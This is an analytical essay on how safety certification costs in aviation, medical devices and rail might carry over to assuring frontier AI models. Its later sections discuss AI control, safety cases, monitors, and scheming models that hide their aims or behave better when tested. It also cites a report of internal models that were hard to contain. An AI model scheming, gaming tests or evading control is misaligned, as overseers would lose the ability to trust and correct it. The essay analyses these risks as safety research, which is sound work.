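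It is also unclear how much the indicators help. Kugler (2015), in *Enhancing General Aviation Aircraft Safety With Supplemental Angle Of*, analysed 1,616 approaches to landing and found that adding an indicator did not make a stable approach significantly more likely. More encouragingly, a later study at the University of North Dakota found that pilots with indicators lowered the nose about 0.7° more in the final turn before landing, where the committee had identified a badly judged nose angle as a major risk.

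In the most careful experiment, Dillman and colleagues recruited pilots with 50 to 200 hours of experience through three universities and randomly assigned them to four groups, with or without the display and with or without training in how to use it. They measured how much the flight path varied in the last 30 seconds of each approach. On normal approaches the display made no significant difference.

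At one university, pilots with both the display and the training flew the steadiest approaches to runways without guidance lights, but those with only one of the two did worse than those with neither. At one university, untrained pilots with the display also flew the least steady approaches when their instructors simulated an engine failure. An indicator could therefore distract a pilot who doesn't know how to use it, and so do harm even if its hardware and software have no faults. The results differed between universities, though, so some may be due to chance.

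These studies are weak evidence against the indicators. Indicators are mainly meant to warn of a stall, and a steady approach is only an indirect measure of how well they do so. Accidental stalls are too rare for a study of a few hundred or even a few thousand flights to show whether indicators prevent them.

### Cheaper displays and lighter rules

The FAA extended the idea in 2016 with a policy on "non-required safety enhancing equipment", meaning equipment that an aircraft doesn't need but that might make it safer. Three years later, its magazine FAA Safety Briefing reported that a maker of sun visors had obtained its first approval in six weeks, compared with 18 months to two years by the usual route (FAA, 2019). The founder of AeroVonics, which makes a small cockpit display, said the policy had cut the cost of bringing the product to market by about 90%, though not necessarily the time.

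By February 2019 the FAA had approved only about a dozen products, including USB chargers and tablet mounts, which can have little effect on safety. One official ran the programme part-time, and about half the applicants had never dealt with the FAA. The agency limited the policy to equipment whose failure would have only minor effects, so it turned away complicated autopilots that move the flight controls. The limit is a sensible way to keep F small, but it excludes some of the devices that might save the most lives.

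Displays are a more promising case. Many older aircraft use a mechanical instrument driven by a vacuum pump to show the pilot which way is up. If the instrument fails in cloud, the pilot may have no other reference to the horizon. FAA research indicates that electronic instruments fail less often and cost less to maintain, according to GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020).

In April 2016 the FAA let owners of some Cessna and Piper aircraft replace a mechanical instrument with an electronic display from Dynon that cost less than $2,300. AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016) reports that it was the first such display the FAA had allowed without the traditional equipment approval. EAA held the supplemental type certificate (STC) for the installation and charged its members $100 to use it, according to AVweb's *EAA, Dynon Expand STC Program For GA Aircraft*.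 A larger version started at $3,195 (Kitplanes' *EAA STC Expanded to Include Dynon’s 7-Inch EFIS-D100 and Additional Eligible Aircraft*). Dynon still verified the display against an ASTM standard, and EAA flew it in a Cessna while the FAA observed. EAA says many manufacturers have since used the same route, but it gives no figures for sales or accidents.

The FAA also rewrote Part 23, its design rules for aircraft of up to 19,000 pounds and 19 passengers. Congress had ordered a simpler approval process in 2013, and FAA (2016) replaced detailed instructions with requirements that state the result a design must achieve. For example, one general requirement on instruments and their markings replaced 32 specific ones. Manufacturers can show they meet a requirement by following an industry standard or proposing their own method.

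The new rules took effect in August 2017. A Garmin executive told the FAA's magazine that the rules had helped the company bring out a cheaper electronic flight instrument and autopilot. However, by July 2020 the FAA had not finished approving any completely new aircraft design under them, and some applicants had spent considerable time matching the industry standards to the rules. By March 2025 approvals were taking less time, according to GAO, but so few aircraft designed under the new rules were flying that the FAA expected it would be quite some time before it could analyse their safety.

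Strict rules can also backfire by leading people to use aircraft that no rule effectively covers, as happened before the light-sport category existed. By the early 2000s people were flying two-seat machines that were too heavy to count as ultralights and impractical to certify under Part 23. There were no design standards or required training for these machines, and accidents were increasing. In 2004 the FAA created a light-sport category in which manufacturers declare that their aircraft meet industry standards.

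A 2025 rule, MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification), extends this category to larger and more capable aircraft. It replaces the weight limit, 1,320 pounds for most aircraft, with limits based mainly on stalling speed. The part that covers new aircraft took effect in July 2026, so it is too early for accident figures.

### What the accident rates can show

The fatal accident rate in American general aviation has fallen since these reforms, but not steadily. The figures for 2017 to 2024 are from the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), and the 2025 estimate, made six weeks before the fiscal year ended, is from GAJSC (2025).

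| Fiscal year | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 0.95 |
| 2020 | 0.91 |
| 2021 | 0.75 |
| 2022 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 0.71 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 0.68 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 0.60 |

The rate rose for two years after the new Part 23 took effect, and the long-term decline began well before any of the reforms. The pilots' association AOPA calculates that the rate has fallen 55% since the early 1990s. AVweb's *What AoA Indicators Don't Do That They Should* puts the rate at more than 2.0 in the early to mid-1970s.

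AOPA's fatal accident rate, which differs from the FAA's, fell from 0.65 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2024. The number of fatal accidents fell by 22, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). In noncommercial aircraft, fatal accidents with mechanical causes fell from 33 to 21. More than half of the decrease therefore came from accidents with mechanical causes, which an angle-of-attack indicator would rarely prevent.

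Loss of control remains the leading cause of death in fixed-wing general aviation, accounting for 44% of deaths from 2016 to 2025 (Walsh 2026, *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows*). In 2014 the FAA blamed it for nearly 40% of fatal accidents. Deaths and fatal accidents are different measures, but the comparison gives no sign that the indicators have made a large difference.

A moderate safety benefit would be too small to detect in national figures. If one aircraft in ten carried an indicator that prevented a quarter of its loss-of-control deaths, total deaths would fall by about 1%, or three or four a year out of roughly 340. By comparison, deaths rose by 53 between fiscal years 2021 and 2022. The FAA was also making other changes at the same time, including training campaigns and weather cameras at airports and mountain passes. To detect the benefit, researchers would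 have to compare accidents among similar aircraft with and without the indicator, and no published study appears to have done this.

### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to take it several times a day or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the body over the years, and a severe shortage can kill within days, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. Software that controls an insulin pump can therefore do serious harm directly, unlike the software in a cockpit indicator.

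Some patients did not wait for an approved product. They connected a commercial glucose sensor and insulin pump to free software on a phone or a small computer. Every five minutes the software predicts the user's glucose level and adjusts the flow of insulin. Users had to assemble the system themselves because selling a finished one would have required authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator.

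| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Dana Lewis and two collaborators in the United States get the first system of this kind working |
| February 2015 | They publish a design for others to build, called OpenAPS |
| 2016 | Volunteers release Loop, which runs on an iPhone |
| September 2016 | The FDA approves Medtronic's 670G, the first commercial system to adjust background insulin automatically |
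| December 2019 | The FDA authorises a more capable system, Tandem's Control-IQ |
| January 2023 | The FDA clears Tidepool Loop, a version of the volunteers' software |

Loop's users had it more than six years before a cleared version existed. The FDA caused only part of that delay. Tidepool, a non-profit, announced its plan to seek clearance in 2018 and applied around the end of 2020, and the review took about two years. After clearance, Tidepool still needed a pump manufacturer as a partner, and the first pump sold with its software reached American patients in 2025.

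A randomised trial supports the home-built systems. Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 children and adults in New Zealand to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over 24 weeks, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and fell from 58% to 55% in the second. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. Lewis co-wrote the paper, but random assignment and automatic glucose readings leave limited room for bias.

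The trial provides much stronger evidence of benefit than of safety. Its 44 users accumulated only about 20 person-years on the system. By the 3/T rule used for failure-free flight hours, 20 person-years without a severe episode can rule out only rates above about one episode per user every seven years.

The larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum and colleagues, 2021), was observational and followed 558 new users of Loop for six months. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. They reported 18.7 severe low-glucose episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. The study had no control group, and some people may have started using Loop because of a few bad months, so part of that tenfold drop would probably have happened anyway. Even so, the results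 don't suggest that the uncertified software was causing widespread insulin overdoses. Tidepool used data from these users of uncertified software to support its FDA application for a certified version.

The argument that certification delays safer equipment is more convincing for insulin systems than for aircraft, because the two studies measured the benefit directly. But they don't show how much patients lost by waiting for approval. From 2017 patients could buy an approved system with some of the same functions, so the delay after that deprived them of less than the 14-point benefit measured in the trial. People who built their own systems also avoided much of the wait, so the loss fell mainly on those who lacked the skill or confidence to build one.

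### Positive train control

American railways took decades to adopt positive train control, but the cost of approving it was a small part of the reason. Like ETCS in Europe, the system applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. Accident investigators had called for something like it since about 1970. Congress required it on major routes in 2008, weeks after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways did not finish until December 2020.

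| Cause of delay | What happened | Approval cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth | mostly no: equipment, installation and upkeep |
| Radio | Railways had to obtain suitable frequencies, and in 2013 the communications regulator held up thousands of masts to review their effect on historic and tribal sites | no: a separate kind of permission |
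| Installation | Railways had to equip locomotives and track, train crews, and make each other's systems work together | no |
| Politics | Congress extended the deadline in 2015 after railways warned that they would stop some trains | no |
| Safety approval | Each railway needed the FRA to accept a safety plan and certify its system | yes |

The safety approval cost little compared with the rest, but it came near the end, so it could have delayed some railways. The FRA reduced any delay by letting them run ordinary trains under the new system before it granted full certification.

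Whatever delayed positive train control, people died while it was out of use. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control would have slowed the train, but Amtrak had not yet switched the system on there. Within days, Amtrak adapted an older speed-control system to protect the same curve. It could have provided much of the protection there years earlier without certifying anything new.

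### Failures that certification prevents

Certification also keeps out devices that would have failed, and nobody can observe the accidents those devices would have caused. The studies of insulin systems covered software that had survived years of use by skilled and attentive people, so they don't show what would happen if any company could sell an untested program to any patient. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after a patient using one received an overdose of insulin and needed medical treatment.

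Home-built aircraft are a partial test of a market with few approval requirements, because their owners have long been free to install cheap uncertified electronics. The NTSB found in 2012 that their fatal accident rate was several times higher than that of factory-built aircraft. This is only weak evidence for certifying equipment, since the airframes, engines and pilots differ too, but it does show that cheap safety equipment can't make up for every other risk.

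Regulators also have a reason to be too strict. The public will blame them if a device they approved kills someone, but if a pilot dies because a useful device was too expensive, investigators will record a loss of control and nobody will mention the approval process. Regulators made the opposite mistake with the 737 MAX, when weak scrutiny of MCAS let a dangerous function into service.

The case for light approval is therefore strongest for devices that only give information, or that leave users no worse off if they fail. A device that can move a control surface or inject a drug needs better evidence, although trials and monitored early use might supply some of it more cheaply than full certification. Investigators already record small-aircraft accidents, so the FAA could learn much more about both sides of the inequality by keeping a register of which small aircraft carry which devices.

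## What the record implies for assuring frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6. They are hard to class as harmless or dangerous because the same model may draft an email for one user and run a company's computers for another. No regulator yet certifies them as the FAA certifies flight-control software. The assurance tax is the extra money and time that comparable rigour would add to developing them.

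### The tax on money

Suppose a share s of a system's development cost goes into parts that need rigorous assurance, and assurance multiplies the cost of those parts by m. The rest costs the same as before, so:

assurance tax = s × (m − 1)

The table uses two multipliers from avionics. The first, 1.8, is Hilderman's estimate for Level B compared with safety-minded but uncertified software. The second, 5, is from the middle of Rockwell Collins's range.

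| Share needing assurance | Tax at m = 1.8 | Tax at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% | 120% |
| 100% | 80% | 400% |

Avionics developers keep s small by partitioning, but a large model is difficult to partition because training adjusts its billions of numbers, called weights, together. Nobody can isolate the weights used for medical questions and develop them to a higher assurance level than those used for jokes. Much of the knowledge a model uses to repair a security flaw also helps it exploit one.

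Developers can separate a model from the software that controls which files it may open or blocks some of its commands, and that software can be small and carefully assured. This works well when harmful commands are easy to recognise. But a monitor that checks 2,000 lines of code for a hidden weakness must be almost as good at analysing code as the model that wrote them, so it can't be simple. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns neural networks in aircraft, cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Proof, monitoring and design restrictions each met only some of the certification objectives.

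The multipliers also come from projects in which most of the cost was people's time, whereas most of the cost of a frontier model is computing hardware. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the investment behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at €457 million, including €41 million for staff. If assurance multiplied only the staff cost by five, it would add €166 million, or 36%. For a model trained by the same number of people with nearly five times as much computation, it would add 8%. These percentages are probably too low, because The Future Society charges the full price of the chips to one model, although a company can use them for several. If assurance meant retraining the model each time it failed, the multiplier would apply to the computing cost as well, and the added cost could approach 400%.

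### Nothing to trace

These calculations assume that a developer could do the assurance work by spending enough. But some of the most expensive assurance activities in avionics can't be done on a neural network, however much the developer spends.

Traceability links each piece of a system's behaviour to a requirement and to the code that implements it. An AI developer chooses the training data and goals, and training sets the weights. The developer can write general rules, such as a ban on helping people build weapons, and test whether the model follows them. But it can't link a rule to the weights that make the model follow it.

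Structural coverage fails in a different way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Measuring coverage on the HETE-2 satellite was slow but exposed real faults, whereas measuring it on a neural network would take almost no effort and reveal almost nothing.

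Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, might one day supply the missing links. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully, which has proved difficult, towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising. Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

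Low-cost AI-written proofs can't establish that a frontier model "gives no dangerous advice" either, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove and nobody has written one for that requirement.

### The tax on time

Delay needs its own estimate because a company with plenty of money can still fall behind its competitors. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. At that rate, the lead is about four months.

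If Anthropic had held the model back for six months of assurance while its rivals kept to the trend, they would have gained seven points and reached 176, leaving the model two points behind at release. The actual lead was much shorter than four months. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and eight days later Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model roughly tied it.

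If every developer had to spend the same six months on assurance, their order would not change, and customers would get each model half a year later. A developer that escaped the rule would gain seven points on everyone else. So the commercial cost of delay depends mostly on who has to comply, and much less on how long assurance takes.

The loss also depends on whether the company can build its next model during the assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that it completes a model every four months and gains 14 points a year. If it can keep building during a six-month assessment, it stays seven points behind. If it must finish each assessment before starting the next model, the cycle grows to ten months and its progress drops to 5.6 points a year, so it falls another 8.4 points behind every year.

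The six-month figure also depends on the model passing the first time, which the F-35's 30R08 software did not do. Avionics teams avoid repeating every test by showing that a correction did not affect the rest of the software's behaviour. An AI developer would struggle to show this after retraining a model, because retraining can change all its weights at once.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a developer that has shown that its largest model is safe can avoid repeating most of the assessment for smaller, related models with similar safeguards, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

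### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators have started to accept neural networks, but only small ones in minor roles. The record therefore contains no multiplier for a learned component at Level A or B.

In the United States, the best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company gave the FAA the network's design and intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA accepted this as a way to comply, but it did not relax any of the usual assurance because the network was only a small part of the product. Level D was probably the easiest place to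 start, since DO-178C requires no evidence at that level about detailed requirements or source code, which a network can't supply in the usual form.

Europe started with general guidance instead of individual projects. EASA (2026) classifies AI by the role of the human user. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the DO-178C levels. EASA's guidance for early applicants covered networks that learn from prepared examples and then stay fixed, but it excluded any learned component at DO-178C Level A or B.

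In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI rules, for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone website 120magl, reports that the proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. If that summary is right, the rules could allow some Level B functions that the earlier guidance excluded. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

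The industry's own standard is also unfinished. The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will stop at Level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

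Both the standard and EASA's guidance replace some checks on code with checks on data and training, which they call learning assurance. The developer has to show that:

- the training data represent the conditions in which the network will work;
- the network performs well on separate data that it did not learn from;
- small disturbances in the input don't upset it;
- the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one the team trained.

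EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data.

A frontier model would fail at the first of these. The FAA expects the data to cover the valid inputs, which is feasible for a function that recommends an altitude but not for a model that accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the sensible ones, and users routinely submit whole documents.

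There seem to be no cost figures for certified learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European approvals would increase costs dramatically, probably enough to keep the technology out of aircraft. They give no amounts, and their employers would have to pay for both approvals. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

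### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

There are more cost estimates for the EU's AI Act than for any other AI rule. The Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, separately from general-purpose models, which include the frontier models.

The most quoted figure concerns the first group. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, forecast that the act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It based this on a study for the European Commission that estimated compliance costs at 17% of investment in an AI system. CEPS, a research institute that co-wrote the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending. CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk, which would cut the €31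 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, replied in Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the economy was exposed, which would bring the total to about €11 billion. The Commission answered that it was wrong to assume that every AI application in those sectors would count as high-risk. It also argued that companies had to make their products accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller said that if companies had to do this anyway, the law was unnecessary. Here too, certification cost is hard to separate from assurance cost, and neither side had measurements.

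The forecast for 2025 could not have come true, because the high-risk rules were not yet in force. They now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still used the old figure several years later.

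Estimates of the cost per system are closer together. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. DeepLearning.AI's *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's statistics office that a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards. These costs are a burden for a small company but not for a frontier developer.

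The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €1.4 million for the largest general-purpose models, or 0.07% of investment, and about €0.8 million for much smaller ones, or 1.34%. It assumed that the developer would add five people for three to five months, pay for an outside evaluation, and keep better records. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate low, although it assumed high San Francisco salaries, which raised the estimate. It also based the estimate on a European Parliament draft that differs from the final law.

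The 0.07% is a certification cost that excludes the testing developers already did and covers far less work than an avionics regulator would expect. For the largest model, the work takes five people just over five months, or 2.2 person-years. The Brazilian flight-control team spent about 64 person-years more than its cost model predicts for a program of that size with ordinary reliability and documentation. The Future Society's figure therefore shows that light rules are cheap to comply with, but it gives little idea of what rigorous assurance would cost.

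No leading AI developer appears to publish what it spends on testing before a release, so outsiders cannot compare the estimate with actual practice. The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and enforcement may eventually produce some figures.

### Safety cases for AI

Because no standard tells an AI developer what evidence is enough, many researchers favour the safety case, in which the developer makes its own argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

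- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could get past the safeguards but would not try.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Inability is probably the cheapest argument to support, since testers only have to look for dangerous skills and find none. But it no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough, and the developer then needs one of the three harder arguments.

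The idea of writing safety cases for AI has spread quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this research in their safety policies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has written outline cases for inability and control. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues think that developers can already write rudimentary cases but will need research breakthroughs to write convincing ones for much more capable systems.

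A safety case could cost less than following a general standard because the developer can skip evidence that doesn't bear on its own system, as Rushby argued for aircraft. The danger is that a safety case may be persuasive without being sound. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think otherwise. The worthless safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows that this can happen even in an experienced industry. Independent review reduces the risk but adds cost and delay.

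### Would companies finish the work?

AI companies might not use even a sound method, and Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, argues that they won't if progress is fast. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of showing that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low, for example below 0.25% over the life of the company.

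Much of his argument concerns scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well while people are watching. His reasoning has the same form as the formula for software that acts on demand:

P(catastrophe) = P(model is scheming) × P(catastrophe, given that it is)

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will be good enough to bring the first factor down to 3%. To reach 0.25%, the safeguards would then have to stop a scheming model about eleven times in twelve. He sees a 40% chance that a company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction through safeguards and stay competitive. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of achieving both is about 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. The company must also protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, and he thinks it is very unlikely to manage this within four years.

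These probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and he says that others might be two to four times more optimistic about scheming. His claim about how companies would behave has better support. He expects that no company would voluntarily stop until it had a good safety case, because it would lose its place at the frontier during a pause of several years. The index figures suggest that a company could lose its lead in even six months. Manufacturers in other industries have also protected their schedules when they could, as Boeing did with the 777.

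Greenblatt does not address a pause that governments impose on every developer, because he thinks it unlikely. His argument is therefore weak evidence against a rule that binds all developers, under which none would fall behind the others by pausing. He doubts that a responsible company should pause alone, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals. He would rather researchers produced clear evidence of danger, which might change what companies and governments do.

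In the more ambitious *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that developers should bear the burden of proof. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a way to verify that the AI has only those effects. They think such guarantees could be feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

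Verification has become much cheaper since the paper was published, because AI can now produce many of the proofs. The other two parts are the obstacle. Engineers could plausibly write them for an AI that controls a chemical plant, where the dangerous temperatures and pressures are known. For a general assistant, they would have to describe how a conversation might affect people, and a mistake in that description would undermine the guarantee, just as the wrong hazard class undermined the assessment of MCAS. No worked example exists at the scale of a frontier model, so the claim about competitiveness remains untested.

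### Whether aviation is the right comparison

Some critics think the comparison with aircraft is misleading because the risks from AI are adversarial. Unlike a faulty sensor, a scheming model might try to pass its tests, and a criminal looking for a way around its safeguards will keep trying until one works. The 3/T rule for failure-free hours assumes that the test inputs resemble those in service. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even a million good answers are weak evidence of how it will behave when it isn't being tested.

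This objection is strong against statistical testing but weaker against the rest of the aviation record, because independence, controlled changes and clear responsibility for evidence also help against adversaries. The partitions on Boeing's helicopter, for example, withstood professional attackers. But they depended on a small, formally verified kernel, and an AI company would still have to decide what to let the model do through the permitted links.

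Assurance also looks cheaper for AI than for aviation because its cost can be spread more widely. An avionics supplier may have only 500 aircraft over which to spread its costs, while a frontier model can serve hundreds of millions of people. If rigorous assurance added €1 billion to the cost of a model with 500 million users (both figures are invented), it would add €2 per user. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer, though it could deter a small one, as it does in railway signalling.

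### AI labour

If AI did most of the assurance work, the cost and schedule burdens might both fall. Greenblatt estimates, optimistically, that earlier AI systems could add about six years' worth of safety and security research before the expert-level systems arrive. But about five of those years would come from AI that speeds up research tenfold, and the company would first have to show that this AI was not sabotaging the work.

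Machine-checked proofs avoid that problem, but no comparable check exists for a judgement that a model is trustworthy. AI labour should therefore cut the cost of assurance most where a machine can check the result, as in the permission software around a model, and least where the evidence is a matter of opinion.

AI may also speed up the development of new models. If it made assurance three times as fast, a six-month process would take two months. But if it also tripled the pace of progress, to 42 points a year, a two-month delay would still put a developer seven points behind. That gap shrinks only if AI speeds up assurance more than it speeds up development.

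### Models that companies keep to themselves

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

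The report counts against any claim that developers could now write a strong control argument for their best models. It also qualifies Greenblatt's prediction, since both companies have said publicly that safety might delay them. But neither has committed to waiting for a high-assurance safety case, and holding back a release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An aircraft that never enters service earns nothing, so its manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator. An AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research, including research on its successor. If a rule applied only to release, customers would wait while the company's development continued at nearly full speed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A rule that covered internal use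 would address that risk, but each assessment would then hold up the next model, which is the more burdensome kind of delay.
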